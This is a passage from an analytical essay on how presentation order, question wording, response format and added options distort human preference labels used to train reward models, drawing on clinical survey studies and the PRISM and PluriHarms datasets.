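Most developers can have software randomize the order of the two answers, which taklittle effort and removes most of the problem, but it does not recover the true difference in reward. Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by 1 on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, and that annotators add 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. A's log-odds are then 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 when it comes first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it comes second. These correspond to A winning about 86% and 55% of comparisons. If each order is used half the time, A wins about 70% overall, which gives log-odds of about 0.87 instead of 1.

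| Placement of A | Share choosing A | Log-odds the reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 85.8% | 1.80 |
| Always second | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Random | 70.4% | 0.87 |
| Any, if annotators had no position bias | 73.1% | 1.00 |

With random placement, A's share is the average of 85.8% and 55.0%, or 70.4%, and the logarithm of 70.4/29.6 is 0.87. The result would stay below 1 even with more labels, because choice rates flatten out as they approach 100%. The first position therefore raises A's share by only 12.7 points, while the second lowers it by 18.1.

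Random placement keeps the answers in the right order. If A and B are equally good, A's win rate averages 50% across the two positions, and if A is better, it still comes out ahead. A uniform shrinkage of 13% would do little harm, but the shrinkage grows with the bias. If the first position added 2 instead of 0.8, the recovered difference would be only 0.45. Annotators may well rely on position more for long, technical answers than for short ones. A reward model would then learn weaker preferences about medical explanations than about greetings, even if people cared about both equally.

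The shrinkage also depends on how far apart the answers are. With the original bias of 0.8, a true difference of 3 would come out as 2.74, a loss of 9%. Close comparisons lose a larger share of the true difference, and they are also the ones where presentation is most likely to decide the label.

An even split between first and second positions is weak evidence that annotators are unbiased, because their opposing biases can cancel out. Suppose half the annotators add 0.8 to the first answer's score and the other half add 0.8 to the second's. When A comes first, 85.8% of one half and 55.0% of the other choose it. When A comes second, the two percentages swap. A wins 70.4% of the time in both positions, so the pooled data show no position effect, yet the reward model still learns a gap of 0.87 instead of 1.

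Order biases can also cancel within one person. The players in the second game experiment tended to favor the last agent in one task and the first in the other, so pooling the two tasks would have shown a smaller bias than either task alone.

A developer can check whether annotators differ by counting how often each one picks the first answer. In the example, an annotator who favors the first answer would pick it about 65% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, chance variation is around five percentage points, so a bias of this size would usually stand out. The check requires recording who gave each label and which answer came first. A statistical model can also use the recorded positions to estimate the position effect and remove it.

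### Which attribute comes first

Randomizing where answers appear on the screen does not control for the order of facts within each answer. Readers who skim may miss a side effect mentioned in the last paragraph, while careful readers may remember it best because they read it last. Medical researchers can test for such effects by varying the order of attributes in a discrete choice experiment.

In *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2025) asked 2,463 adults in the UK and Australia to make 13 choices each between two hypothetical lives. Each description gave the life's duration and the severity of 13 problems, such as poor hearing, anxiety and loneliness. About half of the participants in each country saw the health problems first, and the rest saw the wellbeing problems first. Pain was always listed last.

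The researchers compared 78 coefficients between the two orders, each measuring how much a given severity of one problem lowered the value of a life. Four differed at the 5% level, and chance would produce about that many, since 5% of 78 is 3.9. The paper's list of test scores seems to contain seven above the usual cutoff of 3.84, but if the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or more in roughly one such study in ten.

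The case for an order effect is a little stronger than this count suggests. When Wang and colleagues pooled the two orders in one regression, hearing and mobility had significantly more influence in both countries in the wellbeing-first version, where they came later. In the UK, for example, the worst level of hearing lowered the value of a life by 0.197 in that version and by 0.120 in the other, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Coincidence is less convincing when separate samples agree. But depression, which the researchers also counted as a health problem, had less influence in the UK when it came later, so neither primacy nor recency explains the whole pattern.

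Small changes in coefficients can add up when a description contains 13 problems. When wellbeing came first, the value of the worst possible state fell from −0.634 to −0.791 in the UK but rose from −0.588 to −0.539 in Australia. (Negative values mean that people consider the state worse than death.) It is hard to see why the same change of order would have opposite effects in two countries whose preferences were otherwise very similar, and some of this may be sampling error. The UK groups also differed slightly in age. Wang and colleagues call the evidence from earlier studies inconclusive, since two found no consistent effect and others found that an attribute's prominence depends on its place in the list.

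Order effects could be larger in preference data than in the survey, which gave each problem its own line and highlighted the ones that differed between the two lives, so relevant information was easy to find anywhere in the list. A chatbot's answer can mention a serious side effect only in the fourth paragraph. This doesn't necessarily distort the label, because a patient also reads from the top, and an annotator who prefers the answer that opens with the main risk may be rewarding good writing. The preference becomes an artifact when annotators miss or underrate a fact they would have cared about had they noticed it.

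### Which question comes first

Question order can change how annotators label text. In a study by Beck and colleagues (2022), reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The figures for offensive language changed little, at 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

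The drop may occur because annotators who have already called a tweet offensive feel they have dealt with it and reserve "hate speech" for worse cases, though the percentages can't confirm this. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. That is more offensive language than in either sequence, so the single screen was not a neutral version either. The experiment shows that question order can change annotation, but not how much it changes preferences, because the annotators labeled single tweets instead of comparing model answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites survey research in which questions about opinions were more sensitive to order and wording than questions about facts. Choosing the better of two competent answers is more like giving an opinion than reporting a fact.

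A randomized study of the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire, separates the effect of having answered an earlier question from the effect of being asked later in the interview. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Its older version offers three levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, and the newer one offers five. *Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons* (Cheng and Li, 2026) analyzes a British survey of 2,896 people. One group answered the five-level version about halfway through the interview and the three-level version later, and a second group did the reverse. A third group answered only the five-level version, at the later point.

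Among people who answered the five-level version in the earlier position, 35.4% reported no problems at all. In the later position, the share was 37.9% among people who had not seen the three-level version and 50.7% among those who had already answered it. The 2.5-point difference between positions could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 7.0). Answering the three-level version first raised the share by 12.8 points (8.2 to 17.4). People who have just answered "no problems" on a three-level scale may repeat that answer on a five-level scale, even if they would otherwise have reported a slight problem.

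Interviewers also recorded whether people noticed that they were answering the same questions twice. When an interviewer was present, 53.2% of those who noticed reported no problems on the second, five-level version, compared with 43.0% of those who didn't. This would make sense if people were trying to be consistent. However, noticing wasn't randomly assigned, and the people who noticed were older. The gap remained after Cheng and Li adjusted for age, sex and long-standing illness.

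The study also shows a limit of randomizing the order. In answers to whichever version people saw first, the share reporting no problems was 16.7 percentage points higher for the three-level version than for the five-level version. In the two groups that answered both versions in random order, the average difference was only 6.5 points. Answering one version first pulled answers to the other toward it, and averaging the two orders kept both distortions. If a developer wants to know how annotators would answer a question on its own, some annotators have to answer that question first.

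Cheng and Li warn against generalizing from the EQ-5D, because randomized studies of other health questionnaires have found small or inconsistent order effects. They suspect that effects are stronger when two sets of questions overlap heavily. Questions that ask annotators for a thumbs up or down on an answer and then for a score from one to seven would overlap in this way, much more than questions about factual errors and then tone.

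Earlier questions can also change what people consider when they answer later ones. In a person trade-off, people choose between treating two groups of patients, and the researcher changes the size of one group until the options seem equally good. Someone who considers treating 50 children as valuable as treating 100 adults gives the children's health twice the weight. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) report in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* that Ubel and colleagues found strong order effects in such questions in 2001 and 2002. Some arose because people anchored on the group sizes in earlier questions, and others because earlier questions had made people think about fairness and discrimination.

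In their survey on the age of patients, Peasgood and colleagues start every trade-off with 100 patients in each group, so that any anchoring favors equal treatment, the usual policy. They ask for general opinions about priorities only after the trade-offs, and they show the trade-offs in random order within each type. They expect that a question about children with short lives could otherwise make people think about length of life when they answer a later question about quality of life.

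The order effect most relevant to preference data is probably that an earlier question can change what people consider when they answer a later one. If a form first asks whether either answer could harm the user, annotators may choose the better answer with safety in mind. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the first question may have reminded them of something they care about, and a developer might even want it. But the reward model receives only the final choice. If one batch of labels came from a form with the safety question first and another from a form without it, the difference would look like a change in what people value.

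### Where an item falls in a session

Peasgood and colleagues expect learning to make people's later answers more accurate and fatigue to make them less careful. In a Bradley-Terry model, either would mainly change how strongly choices follow the difference in reward. If fatigue halved an annotator's sensitivity to that difference, a log-odds difference of 1 would become 0.5, and the share choosing the better response would fall from 73% to 62%. The errors would have no particular direction unless tired annotators fell back on a habit, such as picking the response they read first.

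In the EQ-5D study, a later position in the interview had a small effect, which is some evidence against fatigue. But the interview lasted about 20 minutes, and the two positions were halfway and three-quarters of the way through, so they were only about five minutes apart. Annotators who work for hours may tire much more.

Annotators' answers can also become biased as they learn which ones lead to less work. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites several survey studies in which people gave incorrect answers to shorten a questionnaire. Peasgood and colleagues worried that their participants would discover that "no preference" was the quickest way through a trade-off, so they added an extra question for anyone who chose it at the start. If an annotation form requires a written explanation for each report of a harmful answer, annotators have a similar incentive not to report harm, and reports might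 decline over the day for that reason alone.

The items an annotator has just read can also affect the next judgment. One of the Estonian annotators felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. Gailit and colleagues did not measure this contrast effect, but they found that the two annotators' new scores correlated only moderately with their own earlier ones, at 0.58 and 0.42. However, the original annotators had disagreed sharply on 220 of the 250 texts, so scores for ordinary texts would probably be more stable. The annotators could also work wherever they liked, so their surroundings may have affected their scores.

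The Estonian texts appeared in random order, so contrast adds noise. It would add systematic bias if a developer sorted the work, for instance by giving annotators all of an older model's answers before a newer model's. A mediocre answer may earn a high rating after a run of poor ones. Contrast should do less damage when annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, because both follow the same run of earlier answers. If that run raises both by the same amount, the difference in reward between them does not change.

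## Do rating, choosing and rejecting give the same preferences?

To find out which of two answers people prefer, a developer can ask annotators to score each answer, choose the better one or reject the worse one. If people had settled preferences, all three formats would produce the same ranking. Clinical researchers have often asked people about the same treatments or health states in two ways, and the rankings frequently differ.

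### When two methods give opposite preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers often chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* (Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) looked for such preference reversals in medical advice. In the study, 248 students of medicine and economics advised a terminally ill patient about two treatments, one with a high chance of a modest benefit and one with a low chance of a large benefit. The students chose between the treatments and also wrote down how many guaranteed years in perfect health would be as good as each one. While 59.3% of the students chose the safer treatment but valued the riskier one more highly, none did the opposite.

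Careless answers would have produced errors in both directions, so the reversals must have a systematic cause. The usual explanation is scale compatibility, which means that people give more weight to information in the same unit as their answer. Someone answering in years therefore pays more attention to the large number of years that the riskier treatment might bring. Reversals fell to 49.6% when the students worked out each value by going through a list of choices. Medical students did no better than economics students on the medical problem. When asked to write down a number, 59.7% of medical students and 59.3% of economics students reversed their preference. With the list, 55.0% of medical students and 43.1% of economics students did.

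The unit can also change which kinds of items people prefer. Chapman and Johnson (1995), in *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, found that people preferred health items, such as a treatment giving perfect vision, to commodities, such as a day's vacation in Bermuda, when they valued both in life expectancy, but preferred the commodities when they valued both in money. A score from 1 to 7 has no such unit, so scale compatibility is probably a smaller problem for annotators than for patients.

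However, reversals can occur even when nobody has to produce a number. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades (2007), in *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement*, interviewed 300 Spanish adults about life after a stroke. People first ranked several health states, including death, from best to worst. They then chose between two treatments that each offered a 75% chance of full recovery. The patient would die if the first treatment failed, but would live with a permanent disability if the second failed. Since the treatments differed only in what happened after failure, anyone who chose the first apparently considered the disability worse than death.

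Many people's rankings conflicted with their choices. One disability left the patient needing help with walking or with basic activities such as washing. Of the 150 people who judged it, 49 ranked it as better than death but then chose the treatment that risked death, and only one did the reverse. Including people who were indifferent in one task but not the other, 43% gave conflicting answers. The figures for three other disabilities were 9.3%, 24% and 18%.

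Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades suspected that the labels "high dose" and "low dose" had influenced people, so they removed the labels in a second experiment with 100 participants. They also had people build the ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining state. For the same disability, 33% still gave conflicting answers. One possible reason is that ranking a disabled life below death raises ethical objections that choosing a risky treatment does not. Another is that people expected to be disappointed if they survived with a disability after a treatment that was likely to bring recovery. The researchers saw no reason to trust one task over the other.

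Firm preferences depend less on how people are asked for them. Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing preference reversals*, had 250 students choose between risky treatments and value them three times in one session. Reversals fell from 129 in the first round to 74 in the second and 76 in the third. For one pair of treatments, 26.8% of the students whose repeated choices varied showed a reversal overall, compared with 8.8% of those who always chose the same treatment. For another pair, the figures were 37.3% and 17.8%. Annotators would therefore be most likely to reverse their preferences on close comparisons, but consistent annotators could still reverse theirs.

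### Seeing one option or two

An annotator who gives a score often sees one answer, while one who chooses must see at least two, so rating and choosing usually differ in more than the type of response. The number of answers shown matters because some attributes are easy to judge alone and others are hard to judge without a comparison. The harder ones gain weight when options appear side by side. The psychologist Christopher Hsee gave this explanation in the 1990s and called the difference between attributes evaluability.

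*Is 28% Good or Bad?* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2004) tested the idea with descriptions of health care providers. One fertility clinic had a 33% success rate and was 15 minutes away, and another had a 40% success rate and was 45 minutes away. People who saw only one clinic rated the nearer one 7.1 on average and the more successful one 6.2. People who saw both rated the nearer one 5.9 and the more successful one 6.7. Most people can judge a 45-minute trip on its own, but few can judge a fertility clinic's 33% success rate without another clinic's rate to compare it with.

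Each of these differences is borderline significant, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.051. The evidence that the display changed the ratings is stronger. The nearer clinic went from 0.9 points ahead to 0.8 points behind, a shift of 1.7. That shift is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, based on standard errors calculated from the p-values.

Judging options together instead of separately can remove a preference without reversing it. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated one of Hsee's experiments, in which people judge two job candidates who each have a different strength. It reports a clear gap between the candidates when people judged them separately (a standardized difference of 0.47) and almost none when people judged them together (0.05).

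If differences between rating and choosing come from how the options are displayed, people who rate two options side by side should give much the same preferences as people who choose between them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, point out that studies reporting a gap have typically shown options together for choosing but one at a time for rating. They asked which of two cancer programs it was more ethical to fund. One program saved more patients, and the other spared patients a symptom such as chest pain or eczema. When both programs were shown together, people favored the more effective one in 57% of pairs when choosing and 62% when rating. In a second study, the figures were 46% and 42%. Neither difference was significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

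In Lemli and Landy's third study, all participants rated programs, but some saw them in pairs and others one at a time. People who saw both tendonitis programs gave the more effective one an average rating of 6.86 and the other 5.57, a wider gap than the 6.14 and 5.99 from people who saw one at a time. The other pairs showed a similar pattern overall. About half of the participants failed a comprehension check, but including them did not substantively change the results.

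Factual accuracy may often be hard to judge from one answer alone. Suppose two answers give different maximum daily doses of a painkiller. An annotator without medical training might find either dose plausible on its own. An annotator who sees both can tell that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, and has a reason to look up the correct dose. But a comparison can also draw attention to trivial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, argues that relative feedback amplifies subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone, while separate scores can miss subtle differences.

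The better format depends on the purpose. A chatbot user normally reads one answer, so a separate rating may better reflect how friendly or clear the answer will seem to them. But the user also wants the answer to be right, and raters may spot mistakes more easily when they compare answers. A developer could use both formats to find out whether raters prefer different answers in each.

### Ratings and choices for the same model answers

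*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of preference data, compared rating with choosing on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen annotators from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or marked the two as equal. Four people judged every item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. To turn the scores into preferences, they treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner.

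| Share of the 500 pairs | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

People's ratings and choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables imply that the two figures have been swapped.) Ratings favored one answer and choices the other in only 14.2% of all pairs. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so ties account for about three-quarters of the disagreement.

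A tie also means something different in each format. Annotators who chose between answers were instructed to use the "equal" option sparingly. For annotators who rated answers, the researchers identified ties afterward by comparing the scores. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few values to separate them. Ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for choices, and some of that gap may come from these differences in how ties were recorded.

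People also disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement on choices between one annotator and the combined judgment of three others. Cases where only one side calls a tie get half credit in this figure, but none in the 40.6% agreement between the two formats. Giving them half credit there too raises that agreement to 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%. Changing both the format and the annotators seems to have produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator alone.

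The comparison is not quite fair, because the 63% compares two combined judgments, which should be more reliable than one person's. It is also not far above chance. If the ratings had no relation to the choices, the same scoring would still give about 56% agreement, given how often each format produced ties and wins. Both formats are very noisy, and the noise could explain most of the disagreement between them.

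Noise could even explain the true reversals. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of these (14.2/41.5, or 34%). Suppose that the format had no effect, and that each annotator picked the more popular answer in any pair 70% of the time. A majority of three annotators would then pick it 78% of the time, and two separate groups of three would pick different winners in 34% of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and assumes that all pairs are equally close, so it doesn't rule out an effect of format. To separate such an effect from noise, the study also needed to compare two groups of annotators using the same format.

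The clinical studies provide better evidence of a systematic effect because their reversals mostly went in one direction. In the table above, 7.8% of pairs went one way and 6.4% the other, but "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels, so these figures don't measure whether the reversals had a consistent direction. To find out whether choices favor a quality such as accuracy or level of detail, researchers would have to sort the answers by that quality and count the reversals again.

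Bansal and colleagues suggest which qualities each format favored, but their account is inconsistent. According to the paper's abstract, annotators rated denser answers more highly but preferred accuracy when they chose between answers. One of the paper's main examples shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". One answer was a short question, and the other was a rambling story about sharing an orange. Two of the three people who chose between them preferred the story, one because it made a riddle and the other because it made more sense. People who rated the answers separately gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, but gave the story 2, 1 and 2, largely because it broke the instructions.

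In this example, people followed the instructions more closely when rating answers separately than when choosing between them. Both answers had failed the task, so people choosing between them may have based their preference on something else. But this is only one example, and the larger sample doesn't show a general preference for longer answers in either format. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers that scored 7 were about as long as those that scored 3.

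Reversals were somewhat more common when the answers were close. The average difference in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 when they gave different ones. This fits the finding that students with unsteady preferences reversed them more often. But 1.28 points is a noticeable gap on a seven-point scale, so a developer could not remove all the reversals by discarding near-ties.

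Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting preferences differed from those of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Showing the answers together, with the same scale, therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking annotators to choose between them. This agrees with Lemli and Landy's results, but as in the main comparison, noise alone could produce much of the disagreement.

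The best format may depend on the quality being judged. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, so they switched to a yes-or-no question about each reply. A comparison would have made annotators pick one reply even if they saw no difference.

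*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both separate scores and pairwise preferences from people for answers to open-ended questions. In both formats, the scores of language models and reward models matched human judgments less well when people considered the answers similar in quality. These results don't show how often the human scores and pairwise preferences disagreed with each other.

### Choosing the better answer or rejecting the worse one

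Asking people which of two answers is worse may not give the same preferences as asking which is better. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, tested a similar pair of questions on 1,072 people. Participants compared a drug that cost $20 a month and had to be taken six times a week with one that cost $50 a month but had to be taken only once a week. Some were asked "Which medication would you choose?" and others "Which medication would you reject?" The cheaper drug was chosen by 74.9% of the first group, while 58.4% of the second group kept it by rejecting the other drug.

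A Bradley-Terry model would give the cheaper drug a reward advantage of ln(74.9/25.1) ≈ 1.09 from the choices, but ln(58.4/41.6) ≈ 0.34 from the rejections. The same people also judged two jobs. The one with more vacation and less pay won 69.1% of the time when they chose a job and 54.4% when they rejected one.

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. One is that people look for good points when they choose and for faults when they reject. Annotators comparing a bland answer with one that has an excellent plan but a dubious claim could then pick the second answer both when asked which is better and when asked which is worse. The other, the accentuation hypothesis, is that people give more weight to the differences between options when they choose, because choosing involves more commitment or a greater need to justify the decision. Rejecting would then move the split between the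 options closer to 50% without changing which one is ahead.

Both scenarios fit the accentuation hypothesis, since the more popular option's lead shrank but didn't disappear. Chandrashekar and Fillon note that they didn't vary how attractive the options were, so they can't rule out that people look for good points when choosing and faults when rejecting. Their participants may also have found the unusual question harder to understand. If some overlooked the word "reject" and clicked on the drug they wanted, this would also move the result toward 50%. But about a third of participants would have had to make this mistake to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely because the word appeared in bold capitals.

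Best-worst scaling, which health researchers use to measure how much people value different aspects of life, combines the two questions. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* (Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,005 Finnish adults about the lives of people who care for a relative or friend. Each participant read eight lists of seven statements about matters such as sleep, safety and time alone. From each list, they picked the best statement, then the worst, then the second best, then the second worst, making 32 choices in total.

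If v is the value of a statement, the simplest model of these choices is

P(i is best) = exp(v(i)) / sum of exp(v(j)) over the list

P(i is worst) = exp(−v(i)) / sum of exp(−v(j)) over the list

The minus signs mean that the model treats choosing the worst option as the reverse of choosing the best. With only two options, it predicts that the share choosing A as better will equal the share rejecting B as worse. The drug experiment contradicts this, since 74.9% chose A as better and 58.4% rejected B as worse.

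Researchers can relax the assumption in two ways. They can multiply all values by a number between 0 and 1 for worst choices, which makes those choices less decisive but keeps the order of the options. In the drug experiment, that number would be 0.34/1.09, or about 0.31. They can also add separate constants for worst choices, so that some attributes can count more as reasons to reject than as reasons to choose. Nguyen and colleagues included such constants at one stage of their analysis, and let a statement's place in the list affect best and worst choices differently.

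The method is attractive for preference data because an annotator who picks the best and the worst of four answers gives the developer the results of five of the six possible pairs. Three follow from the best pick, which beats every other answer, and two follow only from the worst pick. If annotators look for merits when they pick the best answer and for faults when they pick the worst, the reward model will learn from a mixture of the two standards. A developer may want that for medical advice, where a serious error should count heavily, but one who assumes that annotators use the same standard for both picks won't notice the mixture.

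### Adding another answer

The format also determines which other options people see, and an option can affect people's choices even when nobody picks it. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir found in 1995 that family physicians deciding how to treat a patient with arthritis were less likely to prescribe a new drug when two suitable drugs were available than when there was only one. Choosing between the drugs was apparently so difficult that some physicians prescribed neither.

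This result conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model's usual extension to more than two options. The extension gives each option a share proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(A chosen from A, B and C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

The odds of A against B are then exp(r(A) − r(B)), whatever C is. If prescribing no new drug and prescribing the first drug were equally attractive, each would get 50%. A second drug, just as attractive, would reduce both to a third. A less attractive second drug would reduce both shares by less, but it would still reduce them, because it adds a positive number to the denominator. No set of rewards can make "no new drug" more popular when another drug becomes available, but it did become more popular.

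An added option can also make an existing one more attractive. In 1999, Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman found that physicians were more likely to choose a medication when the options included another that was clearly inferior to it but not to its competitor. This is called the attraction effect. The added option doesn't have to be inferior, though. In the television example in *The Construction of Preference*, adding a large set makes the medium-sized one more attractive.

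This problem arises in preference data when annotators rank several answers at once. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* describes such ranking as a common alternative to pairwise choices, and lists sensitivity to the set of options as a weakness of relative feedback. A developer can split a ranking of four answers into six pairs and train a reward model on each pair as if an annotator had seen only those two answers.

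Suppose answer A is thorough but long, answer B is short and clear, and annotators who see only these two are evenly divided. The developer then adds C, which is as long as A but leaves out an important point. C makes A look more thorough, and 60% of annotators now rank A above B. A reward model trained on these rankings would score A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, although the two were tied without C. The stored pair contains only A and B, so nobody could trace the difference to C.

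Shuffling the answers would not help, because C would still be there. Drawing the other answers from varied sources might help, since they could bias the choice in different directions. But if all four come from a model that usually writes long answers, a thorough long answer will often have the advantage of appearing beside a worse long one, while a short answer will seldom have a similar advantage.

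Splitting a ranking into pairs also makes the data look more plentiful and consistent than they are. If an annotator misreads the best of four answers and puts it last, three of the six pairs will be wrong for the same reason. A ranking can't contain a circular preference, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An annotator who judged the three pairs separately might produce one, which would show the developer that the preference was unstable.

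A developer can test directly whether added answers change preferences by having some annotators compare A and B alone and others rank them in a set of four. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the share preferring A to B should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. The physician studies are a good reason to expect a difference in some sets, but a developer can't use them to predict its size for model answers, which differ in many more ways than two drugs on a short list.

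## How much of the inconsistency in existing preference data is framing?

Researchers usually measure a framing effect by changing how an item is presented. Ghafouri and colleagues instead searched two existing datasets for annotators who had given very different scores to the same or similar content, and found many. Framing could explain some of these cases, but so could carelessness, a lack of opinion, or real differences between the items.

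### How the researchers found inconsistent ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

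In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 on how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help. People scored the prompts rather than answers to them, so PluriHarms isn't strictly preference data.

To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept pairs with a similarity score above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where identical texts score 1. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

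Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those 135 also had identical answers. In the other 70, people may have given different scores because they liked one answer more than the other, which would not be a contradiction. An appendix to the paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. That pool is so large that it probably includes the different answers people saw side by side.

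The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of them equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to get a higher score, for example because it asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 rather than teenagers. The paper's breakdown implies that in at least 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful. Only 82 to 103 of the inconsistent cases came from the equivalent pairs, or 12% to 15% of all 673 cases.

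### Different scores for identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked more closely at 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories and associated each with a different test.

| Category | Test for it | Cases | Example from PRISM |
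|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Ask the same thing again later | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item but keep its meaning | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Change the order, and look for scores that make no sense | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
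| Genuine preference | Check for stable answers that fit the person's other views | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political opinion, rated 63 and 85 |

People without an opinion answer more or less at random, so their answers change when the question is repeated. Constructed preferences can change when new wording brings other considerations to mind. A measurement artifact comes from the task, such as when someone misreads an answer or reverses the scale. A genuine preference should pass all the tests. However, Ghafouri and colleagues allow for real views that have not yet settled, and they include the political example among these.

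None of these tests would reveal that two annotators understand "helpful" differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. A developer could find that out only by interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

The researchers couldn't use the tests to sort the 44 cases, because all 44 had failed the same test. Instead, they judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under "no real opinion". They regard this strong link between content and category as support for the scheme, but it follows almost directly from how they sorted the cases. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

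The 25 cases also can't show how often annotators lack an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 repeats because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and left out those with similar scores. Twenty-five such cases would be a minor problem if people had rated 1,000 answers twice, but a serious one if they had rated only 50 twice.

Some of the 44 may have a simpler explanation. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider starts, because some people did not move it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. Some repeats may also come from a single screen, because after the opening turn people saw two answers from the same model, and a model can easily write "Hi there! How can I help you today?" twice. Someone might then rate one copy and ignore the other.

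The surrounding answers could matter too. A plain greeting may look good beside a rude or confused one and dull beside a warmer one. This would be an effect of the comparison format, and the annotator could still have a real opinion about greetings. The 44 cases are evidence that ratings are unstable, but wording can't be the cause, since the text of the prompt and the answer was the same both times.

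### The same request in different words

The three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms come closer to a test of framing. In one pair, both prompts ask how to manipulate the boron levels in a nuclear reactor and defeat its safety systems. One annotator scored the first version 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons.

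| Subject of the pair | Average score, version 1 | Average score, version 2 | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

A framing effect matters for a reward model when it moves many annotators' scores in the same direction. Only the reactor pair shows such a shift. In the app pair, more than a fifth of annotators changed their score by over 30 points, but the average hardly moved, so the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. The wording may have affected people in opposite ways, or they may have been unsure of their scores. PluriHarms cannot show which, because each person scored every prompt only once. Perhaps a fifth of annotators would have changed their scores as much if they had seen the same app question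 twice.

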